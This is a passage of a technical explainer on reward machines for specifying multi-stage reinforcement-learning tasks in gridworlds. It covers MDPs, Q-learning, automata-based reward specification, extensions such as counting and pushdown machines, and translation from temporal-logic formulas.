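# Reward machines and neural reward machines for specifying multi-task reinforcement-learning objectives in gridworlds

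## Rewards that depend on what happened earlier

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. If a task has several stages, the rule that decides when the agent gets a reward must take account of what the agent has already done. A reward machine is one way to write such a rule. It is a small finite-state machine that reads high-level events, such as "the agent picked up wood", and outputs the reward, while its state records how far the task has progressed. Neural reward machines are a later variant that uses trainable networks for part of the specification. Researchers often test both in gridworlds, which are simulated maps made of square cells.

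Suppose an agent on a grid has to make a plank by fetching wood and then using a toolshed. *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on reward machines by Alechina and Logan, shows this as the first of ten crafting tasks. In a smaller version, the grid is a corridor of three cells, with wood in the left cell, the toolshed in the right cell and the agent starting in the middle. The agent picks up wood by entering the left cell and uses the toolshed by entering the right cell. If it goes left, right, right, it has made a plank and should get a reward of 1. If it goes straight to the right, it should get nothing, even though it reaches the same toolshed cell by the same last move from the middle cell. The agent's position and last action therefore aren't enough to determine the reward.

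### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process (MDP), rules this situation out. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is a finite set of states and $A$ a finite set of actions. The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. In the corridor, the states are the three cells and the actions are "left" and "right". Every move succeeds, so all the transition probabilities are 0 or 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

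A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at step $t+2$ adds 0.81 to this sum. The agent tries to learn an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return from every state.

Most of the methods for learning from reward machines work through the Q-function. $q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ after that. For an optimal policy the Q-function, $q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

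$$q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the agent might reach. An agent that knows $q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value.

At the start, though, the agent knows neither $p$ nor $r$. Tabular Q-learning gets around this with a table that holds one estimate $\tilde q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action. After each real step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent changes a single entry:

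$$\tilde q(s,a) \leftarrow \tilde q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde q(s',a') - \tilde q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the target. Suppose the agent is in a longer corridor, where reaching the toolshed earns a reward whatever happened before, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. It steps right and gets no reward. The entry for that step is 0.2, and the best entry in the cell it reaches is 0.8. The target is then $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, which is 0.52 above the old estimate, so the entry moves a tenth of the way, to 0.252. If the step ends the episode, the target is just $r$, because there is no later value to add. Over many episodes, the value of the toolshed spreads backwards along the corridor, one cell at a time.

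In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the table converges to $q^*$ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of $1/n$ on the $n$-th try of an action satisfies this, but a constant rate of 0.1 does not. The proof also requires a look-up table, and Q-learning with other representations, such as a neural network, may fail to converge. To keep trying every action, agents commonly follow an ε-greedy rule, acting at random with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest entry.

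Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can learn about the best policy from steps that another policy chose. This works because its target uses the best next action in the table, whether or not the agent takes it. On-policy methods need experience from the agent's current policy, whereas off-policy methods can use actions from any source, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes human demonstrations among them. Watkins and Dayan's proof also allows a step to start somewhere other than where the last one ended, and the result still holds if the learner changes several entries at a time. An off-policy learner can therefore use any correct record of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state.

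### When the reward needs a memory

On the plank task, with position as the state, Q-learning has one entry for "go right from the middle cell". It uses that entry both before and after the agent has fetched the wood, although going right is correct only afterwards. More training doesn't help, because no policy that depends only on position does well. An agent that always goes left from the middle moves back and forth between the wood and the middle cell forever, and one that always goes right never gets any wood. The best such policy chooses left or right with equal probability each time the agent is in the middle, which takes seven moves on average when three are enough.

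A reward of this kind is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history of the episode and not only on the current state and action. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, argued that people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and studied decision processes with such rewards. These are now usually called non-Markovian reward decision processes (NMRDPs). Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, define an NMRDP as an MDP whose reward function is $R : (S \times A)^+ \times S \to \mathbb{R}$, which takes the whole sequence of states and actions so far, plus the state just reached, and returns a number. The transition probabilities stay Markovian in this definition, but Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, also treated transitions that depend on history. The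 best behaviour in an NMRDP may depend on history too, so the agent may need to choose actions based on the past as well as the current state.

Many ordinary instructions involve such rewards. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe an agent that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet been served. They add that this reward is non-Markovian if the state records only current requests and deliveries. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on what the designer puts into the state. If the corridor's state included whether the agent is carrying wood, the plank task would be an ordinary MDP.

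A more detailed observation of the present may still omit the history that the reward depends on. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) uses a grid where the agent must visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order. At each step the agent sees a picture of the entire grid, which shows where the agent is standing but not which items it has already visited.

The standard remedy is to translate the NMRDP into an equivalent MDP whose states also record the history that the reward depends on. Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state process, where a proposition $p$ is false in one state and true in the other. The agent earns a reward only the first time $p$ becomes true. The equivalent MDP needs one extra bit of memory, so it has four states, two copies of each original. Only one copy of the "$p$ is true" state gives the reward, and every action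 from there, including staying put, leads to the copies that record that $p$ has already been true. An optimal policy for the four-state MDP gives an optimal history-dependent policy for the original process.

It's harder to see which bits a complicated task needs. Bacchus and colleagues observed in 1996 that such state spaces are often difficult to design by hand. Their main result was an algorithm that builds the larger MDP automatically from rewards written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The agent's memory has to be selective. Keeping the whole history would always work in principle, but with four possible moves per step there are more than a trillion different sequences of 20 moves, so the agent would hardly ever see the same state twice.

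The usual alternative to a hand-specified memory is a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers from step to step and learns from experience what to store in it. This requires no prior knowledge of the task. However, Umili and colleagues note that the stored vector is not guaranteed to make the problem Markovian. The network also lacks a readable structure, and Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, call it a "black box" that is difficult to verify.

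### Symbols, labels and traces

To keep the memory readable, Camacho and colleagues first assume a vocabulary, so that "wood, then toolshed" doesn't have to be written in terms of coordinates or pixels. The vocabulary is a set $\mathcal{P}$ of symbols, or propositions, each of which is true or false at every step. Two are enough for the plank task. The proposition `wood` is true on a step that takes the agent into the wood's cell, and `toolshed` is true on a step that takes it into the toolshed's cell.

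The labelling function connects the symbols to the environment. Camacho and colleagues write it as $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$, where $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{P}$. It takes one step of experience (the old state, the action and the new state) and returns the set of symbols that are true. Two symbols give four possible labels, and ten give 1,024. Because the input includes both the old and new states, a symbol can stand for a change, such as a movement, as well as for a place. Umili and colleagues use a narrower version, $L : S \to \mathcal{P}$, which takes only the current state and returns exactly one symbol, with an extra symbol for an empty cell. The two versions are equivalent in the corridor because no cell holds two items.

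A trace is the sequence of labels that an episode produces. *RM-VLM* (2026) writes it as $\langle L_0, \dots, L_n \rangle$. The successful walk in the corridor gives the trace {`wood`}, { }, {`toolshed`}, and the walk straight to the right gives just {`toolshed`}. Both traces end with the same label, so the reward depends on the labels before it. A trace also leaves out most of the geography, so wandering on the way to the toolshed only adds empty labels.

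Someone has to choose the vocabulary and, where no detector exists, build the labelling function. On a grid with a known map, the function looks up what is in a cell. When the agent sees only images, the function has to recognise objects, and Umili and colleagues point out that learning one for realistic environments can take a lot of labelled data.

### Finite automata, Moore machines and Mealy machines

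A deterministic finite automaton is about the simplest device that can read a trace and store only selected information about it. It has a finite set of states $Q$, an input alphabet $\Sigma$ (here, the possible labels), an initial state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ and a set $F$ of accepting states. The automaton starts in $q_0$, reads the labels one at a time and moves after each one to the state given by $\delta$. It accepts the trace if it ends in a state in $F$. "Deterministic" means that each pair of state and label has exactly one next state.

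Three states are enough for the plank task, with $q_2$ the only accepting one:

| Machine state | Next state on an empty label | Next state on `wood` | Next state on `toolshed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$: no wood yet | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$: wood fetched | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$: plank made | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |

Suppose the agent enters the toolshed first, then goes back for the wood and returns. The trace is `toolshed`, empty, `wood`, empty, `toolshed`. The automaton stays in $q_0$ for the first two labels, moves to $q_1$ on the third, stays there on the fourth and reaches $q_2$ on the last, so it accepts the trace. These machine states are distinct from the environment states, which are the three cells. An agent that observes both the machine state and its cell can go left from the middle cell when the machine is in $q_0$ and right when it is in $q_1$, and finish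 in three moves.

An automaton gives only a yes or no at the end of a trace, but a learning agent needs a number at every step. Two classical machines add an output at each step. A Moore machine assigns an output to each state, using a function from $Q$ to the set of outputs, and emits it whenever it enters or re-enters that state. A Mealy machine assigns an output to each transition, so its output function takes both the current state and the input.

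For the plank, a Moore machine could output 0 in $q_0$, 0 in $q_1$ and 1 in $q_2$. A Mealy machine could output 1 on the transition from $q_1$ to $q_2$ and 0 on all the others. If the episode ends as soon as the plank is made, both machines give the same rewards. If the episode continues, the Moore machine stays in $q_2$ and outputs 1 at every step, so the agent is rewarded repeatedly for a single plank, while the Mealy machine outputs 1 only once. To match the Mealy machine, the Moore machine needs a fourth state, "plank already rewarded", whose output is 0. Toro Icarte and colleagues note more generally that when the outputs are numbers, a Mealy machine sometimes needs fewer states to give the same rewards.

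The choice between Moore and Mealy machines doesn't limit which tasks a designer can express. *Grammatical Inference as a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Problem* (2017) cites a proof that the two are equally expressive if you ignore the output a Moore machine gives before it reads any input. Papers on reward machines use both. Umili and colleagues build on Moore machines that output numbers. Toro Icarte and colleagues' "simple reward machine" is a Mealy machine that outputs numbers, apart from having terminal states.

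## What a reward machine is and what it can express

The Mealy machine for the plank task is almost a reward machine already. It lacks a way to end the episode, and its rewards can't depend on anything except the machine state and the labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues add both. Given a set of propositions $\mathcal{P}$, environment states $S$ and actions $A$, they define a reward machine as a tuple $\langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$:

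- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the initial one.
- $F$ is a finite set of terminal states, separate from $U$. The episode ends when the machine reaches one of them. For a task that never ends, $F$ is empty.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the state-transition function. It takes the current machine state and a truth assignment, which is the set of symbols that are true at this step, and returns the next machine state.
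- $\delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ is the state-reward function. It gives each machine state a whole reward function, not just a number.

Suppose the machine is in state $u$ and the agent's action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. The labelling function returns the true symbols, $\sigma = L(s,a,s')$, and the machine moves to $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$. The agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$, where $\delta_r(u)$ is the reward function for the machine's state before the step.

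A simple reward machine has the same parts except that $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ returns a number, which depends only on the machine state and the symbols. This is enough for most gridworld tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed the general form for a simulated robot with six joints that runs back and forth between two points. The robot earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap and receives a small penalty at every step that depends on the force it applies to its joints. No symbol describes that force, so a simple machine can't output the penalty.

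### Coffee for the office

The usual example is a gridworld office, where the agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break. The symbols `coffee`, `office` and `decoration` are true when the agent is at a location of that kind. The machine has two non-terminal states:

- In $u_0$ (no coffee yet), it moves to $u_1$ if `coffee` is true and `decoration` is false. If `decoration` is true, the episode ends with a reward of 0. Otherwise the machine stays in $u_0$.
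- In $u_1$ (carrying coffee), the episode ends with a reward of 1 if `office` is true and `decoration` is false. If `decoration` is true, it ends with a reward of 0. Otherwise the machine stays in $u_1$.

Here is how the machine processes one successful trace and one failed trace:

| Trace | Step | True symbols | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1 | {`office`} | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
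| | 2 | { } | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| | 3 | {`coffee`} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| | 4 | { } | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| | 5 | {`office`} | $u_1 \to$ end | 1 |
| Failed | 1 | { } | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| | 2 | {`coffee`} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| | 3 | { } | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| | 4 | {`decoration`} | $u_1 \to$ end | 0 |

In the successful trace, the agent enters the office twice, and only the second visit earns a reward. The machine rewards only what the designer specified. If the designer forgot the rules about decorations, the agent would earn the full reward even if it walked over them. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't in general solve this problem.

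### Rewards on edges or on states

The original definition, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), differed slightly by attaching reward functions to transitions, with $\delta_r : U \times U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$. The 2018 version is therefore a Mealy machine, while, apart from its terminal states, the later one is a Moore machine whose outputs are reward functions. The 2018 version also had no terminal states, so the coffee machine needed two extra states, "decoration broken" and "coffee delivered", in which nothing earned a reward.

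The two forms are equally expressive. To turn the later form into the earlier one, put the reward function of each state on all of its outgoing edges. The other direction works because a reward function receives the full step $(s,a,s')$. It can apply the labelling function to that step, work out which edge the machine is about to take and return the reward from that edge:

$$\delta_r'(u)(s,a,s') = \delta_r\big(u,\ \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))\big)(s,a,s')$$

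In the coffee task, the function for $u_1$ would return 1 if $L(s,a,s')$ contains `office` but not `decoration`, and 0 otherwise. The same construction shows that every simple reward machine is a special case of the general one. Toro Icarte and colleagues switched to the Moore form because it is simpler and needs one reward function per state instead of one per edge. But the converted reward functions contain the labelling function, so a designer who changes the labels has to change the rewards too.

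The details of the definition vary between papers. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) assigns a number to each pair of machine states and has one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for failures that the agent can't undo. There, delivering the coffee would lead to the accepting state and breaking a decoration to the rejecting one.

### Why the reward becomes Markovian

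The machine state supplies the memory that the agent's position lacks. The cross-product is the larger decision problem whose states are pairs $\langle s,u \rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. Its actions and discount factor are those of the original environment. For a non-terminal $u$, its transition probabilities are

$$p'(\langle s',u' \rangle \mid \langle s,u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

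and its reward for that step is $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there and all further rewards are zero. Nothing in these formulas refers to earlier steps, so the cross-product is an ordinary MDP.

Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any policy for the cross-product has the same expected discounted return in the original environment with its reward machine, and vice versa. Because the machine is deterministic, a sequence of environment states and actions determines the sequence of machine states, so each episode has the same probability and rewards in both problems. An optimal policy for the cross-product is therefore optimal for the original task, and any method guaranteed to solve MDPs will find one.

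A larger problem is that tracking the reward machine's state enlarges the Q-table. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses an office grid with 15 columns and 11 rows, or 165 positions. With four actions, a Q-table for positions alone has 660 entries. The two non-terminal states of the coffee task's reward machine double that to 1,320.

The agent also has to observe the machine state. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes an earlier system, RMLGym, that computed rewards from a monitor whose state the agent couldn't see. The same action in the same environment state could therefore earn different rewards, and the difference looked random to the agent.

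### What a finite machine can express

A reward machine in the general form needs only one state to express any Markovian reward function $R(s,a,s')$, because the designer can set $\delta_r(u_0) = R$. Krug and Neider point out that a simple machine, by contrast, can't reward the agent for reaching a particular cell unless the labelling function has a symbol for that cell. Their "symbolic reward machines" need no labelling function because their edges carry conditions on the environment state, such as a range of coordinates.

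Loops are also easy to express. A machine for patrolling locations A, B, C and D in order has four states in a ring. It moves to the next state when the agent reaches the next location in the order, and reaching D returns it to the start with a reward of 1. The machine has no terminal states, so the agent can keep earning 1 per lap.

Suppose instead that the agent should leave through an exit after an even number of visits to A. Two non-terminal states, "even" and "odd", are enough. Each visit to A switches between them, and reaching the exit ends the episode with a reward of 1 from "even" and 0 from "odd". This works for any number of visits because the machine only records whether the number is even.

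Counting to a fixed number takes more states. A reward for the third visit to A needs states for zero, one and two visits, plus a terminal state, and a reward for the hundredth visit needs 101 states in all. The number of states grows much faster for tasks whose parts can be done in any order. If the agent must deliver both coffee and mail, the machine needs separate states for when the agent has neither, only coffee, only mail and both. With $n$ items there are $2^n$ combinations, so ten items take 1,024 states.

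All these tasks correspond to regular expressions, which are patterns built from symbols by joining patterns in sequence, choosing between them and repeating them any number of times. The sets of sequences they describe are called regular languages, and finite automata accept exactly these. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express any non-Markovian reward that depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches.

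### How this differs from sub-goal lists and options

A list of sub-goals, such as "get coffee, get mail, go to the office", is a reward machine whose states form a chain. The list fixes one order, so an agent that starts next to the mail still has to walk to the coffee first. The list also can't contain a loop or a rule that ends the task when the agent breaks something. Policy sketches, a list format used with the Minecraft-style gridworld, also fix one order.

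Options are easily confused with reward machines because both divide a task into stages. An option is a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$: a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and the probability of stopping in each state. It specifies how to act, whereas a reward machine specifies what earns a reward and leaves the behaviour open. Suppose the office has two coffee stations, and the nearer one is a long way from the office door. An option trained to get coffee as soon as possible goes to the nearer station, even if using the other would make the whole trip shorter. A policy over the cross-product of environment and machine states can take the shorter route. Designers can also derive options from the edges of a reward machine, but they then lose the guarantee of optimality.

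### Counting without a limit

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that no reward machine can express. The agent has to observe the letter A $N$ times, then B once, then C exactly $N$ times, where $N$ is random in each episode and has no upper limit.

This fails because a machine with ten states, for example, can't end in a different state for each of the eleven traces of 1 to 11 A's. At least two of them, say the ones with four and seven A's, must leave it in the same state. If B and four C's follow, the machine outputs the same rewards in both cases, although only the agent that saw four A's has completed the task. The same argument works for any finite number of states, so the language isn't regular.

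This limit matters less in practice because most experiments cap the length of an episode. If an episode has at most 100 steps, $N$ can't be more than 49, and a machine with about 100 states can handle every case. But the designer loses a short description that works for every $N$.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines also can't express specifications over infinite sequences, which temporal logic can. A reward machine can reward each lap of a patrol, but no finite trace can confirm that an agent keeps returning to A forever, because that condition covers the entire infinite run.

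### Adding counters or a stack

Bester and colleagues' counting reward automaton adds counters to the finite machine. Each transition can raise or lower a counter, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. For the letter task, the machine adds 1 for each A, moves to its second state on B, and subtracts 1 for each C. When the counter returns to zero, the episode ends with a reward of 1. If the agent sees A twice, the counter rises to 2, stays there on B, and falls to 0 after two Cs. The same two non-terminal states and one counter work for every $N$. With two counters, the machine can simulate any computer program.

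Adding counters shortens the description much more than it shrinks the learning problem. The agent's state includes the counter values, so if episode length is capped, the agent has to distinguish about as many situations as it would with the equivalent reward machine. In one of Bester and colleagues' office tasks, the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each person with mail and delivers everything. Their machine has three non-terminal states and two counters, however much mail there is. The equivalent ordinary reward machine needs a state for each combination of machine state and counter values, and Bester and colleagues had to write complex algorithms to generate it.

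They also report that on a variant of the letter task, their agent needed fewer steps of experience than agents with reward machines. However, they gave those agents a separate machine for each value of $N$, so the agents had to learn a separate policy for each value. This may explain some of the advantage, since one larger machine could have covered every value up to a limit.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a pile of symbols from which the machine can read and remove only the top one. In the paper's example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and then retrace its path. The machine puts each outward move on the stack. On the way back, each move has to be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. These machines can express all deterministic context-free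 languages, so they are more powerful than a machine with one counter but less powerful than one with two.

A policy that depends on the whole stack can be enormous, since four directions allow more than a million possible stacks after ten moves. But the agent needs only the top symbol to know which way to go back, so Varricchione and colleagues also trained agents that see only the top $k$ symbols. The agent that saw one symbol learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells. The agent that saw the full stack learned it only in the 5×5 maze, as did an agent with a counting machine trained by ordinary Q-learning. The counting machine had to encode the path as one huge number, and the researchers think its many counter operations ran into the time limit on episodes. The comparison therefore partly measures how well counters suit this task, and the researchers recommend choosing between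 the two machines case by case.

Hiding most of the stack can also prevent an agent from learning the best policy. In another test, the agent had to request one unit of soap for each paint stain, with one to five stains stored on the stack. Only the agent that could see all five symbols learned to request the right amount every time.

Donnelly and colleagues use stored variables to express tasks that regular languages cannot. They write tasks in a language originally designed for monitoring software, in which a rule can require an agent that has moved north by some distance $y$ to then move south by the same distance. Because $y$ can take any value, the corresponding machine may have infinitely many states.

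### Smaller machines for the same tasks

Other extensions are still limited to regular languages but make large machines shorter to write. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let one machine call another, much as a program calls a subroutine. Their machine for making a book calls a machine for making paper and one for making leather, in either order. No machine may call itself, directly or through others, so the chain of unfinished calls has a maximum length. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, which in some cases has exponentially more states and edges. Hierarchies therefore can't express any new tasks, but agents with a hand-written hierarchy learned faster than agents with the equivalent single machine.

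First-order reward machines use quantifiers to shorten the conditions on their edges, which can reduce the number of states. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) gives the example task "visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal". With two yellow checkpoints, an ordinary machine needs six states to cover both orders. A first-order machine needs four, because one edge can have the condition "for all X, X is yellow and visited" and another "there exists a blue X". With ten yellow checkpoints, the ordinary machine needs over a thousand states, while the first-order machine still needs four. The same first-order machine works on maps with different numbers of checkpoints.

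The system must still store which checkpoints the agent has visited. Ardon and colleagues use a buffer of everything the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state. The next machine state depends on that buffer, so the agent's position and the machine state are no longer enough to determine what happens next. Varricchione and colleagues make the related point that first-order logic lets the edges describe richer events but doesn't enlarge the set of expressible tasks the way a stack does.

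### Distances, noise and time

Numeric reward machines handle rewards that depend on a quantity. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) guides an agent towards an object using its distance $d$ from the object. In the fully numeric version, the agent receives $-d$ at every step, and the machine moves to its next state when $d = 0$. The paper extends the simple reward machine, since the general one can already do this with reward functions that read the agent's position.

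The other version keeps true-or-false symbols and gives a small reward $r$ whenever the distance decreases and a larger reward $R$ on arrival. Both versions learned faster than an ordinary machine in a crafting gridworld, but the small reward can discourage the agent from arriving. Suppose two suitable objects are in opposite corners. Every move brings the agent closer to one of them, so it can walk back and forth and collect $r$ forever, for a discounted total of $r/(1-\gamma)$. The shortest path is best only if $r < R(1-\gamma)$. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $r$ must be less than 0.1.

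*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises reward machines to handle rewards that vary randomly. In the paper's mining task, a machine outputs 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for platinum. An ordinary reward machine outputs exactly those numbers every time, so it can't represent random variation in the rewards.

To express deadlines, *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so a reward can depend on how long the agent took between two events. When time passes in whole steps, an ordinary machine can enforce a fixed deadline by counting them, though it needs extra states for each step. Counting doesn't work in continuous time because there are no discrete steps.

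## From temporal-logic formulas to reward machines

Writing a reward machine state by state is manageable for the coffee task but becomes slow and error-prone for larger tasks. A designer can instead write the task as a logical formula and let a program build the machine. The formula is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first developed to verify systems that continually react to their surroundings. LTL formulas use the same symbols as a reward machine, so they need the same labelling function.

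### What the operators mean

An LTL formula combines symbols such as `wood` with the ordinary connectives $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or) and $\to$ (implies). It also has operators that refer to later steps:

- Next, $\mathsf{X}\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true at the next step.
- Until, $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$: $\psi$ is true now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ is true at every step before that.
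- Eventually, $\mathsf{F}\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step. This is short for $\text{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$.
- Always, $\mathsf{G}\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true now and at every later step. This is short for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$.

Some papers write $\bigcirc$, $\Diamond$ and $\Box$ for next, eventually and always. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, define formally when a sequence of labels $\sigma$ satisfies a formula at step $i$, written $\langle\sigma,i\rangle \models \varphi$. Only "until" takes some care:

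$$\langle\sigma,i\rangle \models \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi \iff \text{for some } j \ge i,\ \langle\sigma,j\rangle \models \psi \text{ and } \langle\sigma,k\rangle \models \varphi \text{ whenever } i \le k < j$$

Take a trace that begins { }, {`wood`}, {`factory`}. At its first step, $\neg\text{factory}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{wood}$ is true, because the agent doesn't use the factory before it gets wood. But $\text{wood}\,\mathsf{U}\,\text{factory}$ is false, because neither symbol is true at that step.

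Nesting the operators puts events in order. The plank task is $\mathsf{F}(\text{wood} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{toolshed})$, which holds if `wood` is true at some step and `toolshed` is true at that step or later. A single step where both symbols are true is enough. To require `toolshed` at a later step, the designer can write $\mathsf{F}(\text{wood} \wedge \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,\text{toolshed})$, though this makes no difference on a grid where no cell holds two items.

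LTL describes infinite traces, but most episodes end. LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi study in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, uses the same syntax for finite traces. The last step has no successor, so $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ is always false there, and $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to hold only through that step. As a result, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}a$ means that $a$ is true infinitely often on an infinite trace, but only that $a$ is true at the last step of a finite one.

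### Reward machines as a common format

To turn a formula into a reward machine, a translator first builds a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, and then adds rewards to it. Camacho and colleagues proposed in 2019 that designers do this for any suitable specification language, with reward machines as the "lingua franca". Without a shared format, every language would need its own version of any learning algorithm that exploits the structure of the task.

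Toro Icarte and colleagues list languages that can be translated into reward machines. The list includes LTLf, parts of LTL, a version of LTL for describing the past, and regular expressions. It also includes subsets of TLA+, a language for designing concurrent systems, and of Golog, a programming language for agents. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention a tool by Middleton and colleagues that does some of these translations.

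In Camacho and colleagues' scheme, the designer writes a list of pairs $(r_i : \varphi_i)$. At each step, the agent receives $r_i$ for every formula $\varphi_i$ that its trace so far satisfies. The reward machine runs the formulas' automata side by side, so its state is a tuple with one state from each. If the automata have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ states, the machine needs at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states. For example, a five-state automaton for one crafting task and a three-state automaton for another give at most 15 machine states.

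Like the Moore machine for the plank task, this scheme keeps rewarding one achievement unless the episode ends, because once a trace satisfies $\mathsf{F}\,\text{toolshed}$, every extension of that trace does too. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the reward only on the step when the formula first becomes true. Camacho and colleagues instead change the formula for the coffee task. They use the abbreviation $\text{final} = \neg\mathsf{X}\,\text{true}$, which is true only at the last step of a finite trace, to require that once the agent has coffee, it is at the office only at the final step. A trace that continues past the delivery and returns to the office then no longer satisfies the formula.

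### The bridge task, symbol by symbol

One of Camacho and colleagues' examples is the task of making a bridge. The agent has to get both wood and iron, whichever comes first, and then use the factory. As a formula, this is

$$\varphi_{\text{bridge}} = \underbrace{\mathsf{F}(\text{wood} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory})}_{W} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{\mathsf{F}(\text{iron} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\text{factory})}_{I}$$

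Formula progression gives a way to build the automaton by hand. It rewrites the formula after each step so that only what remains to be done is left. Toro Icarte and colleagues use these rules, adapted from work by Bacchus and Kabanza on planning:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, p) &= \text{true if } p \in \sigma, \text{ and false otherwise} \\
\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \neg\varphi) &= \neg\,\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \\
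\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi \wedge \psi) &= \mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \wedge \mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \\
\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \mathsf{X}\varphi) &= \varphi \\
\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi) &= \mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee \big(\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \wedge \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the label of a single step. For "eventually", the last rule simplifies to $\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \mathsf{F}\varphi) = \mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \vee \mathsf{F}\varphi$, which means the agent either satisfies $\varphi$ starting now or still has to satisfy it later. A sequence satisfies a formula at one step exactly when it satisfies the progressed formula at the next step, so we can discard the original formula.

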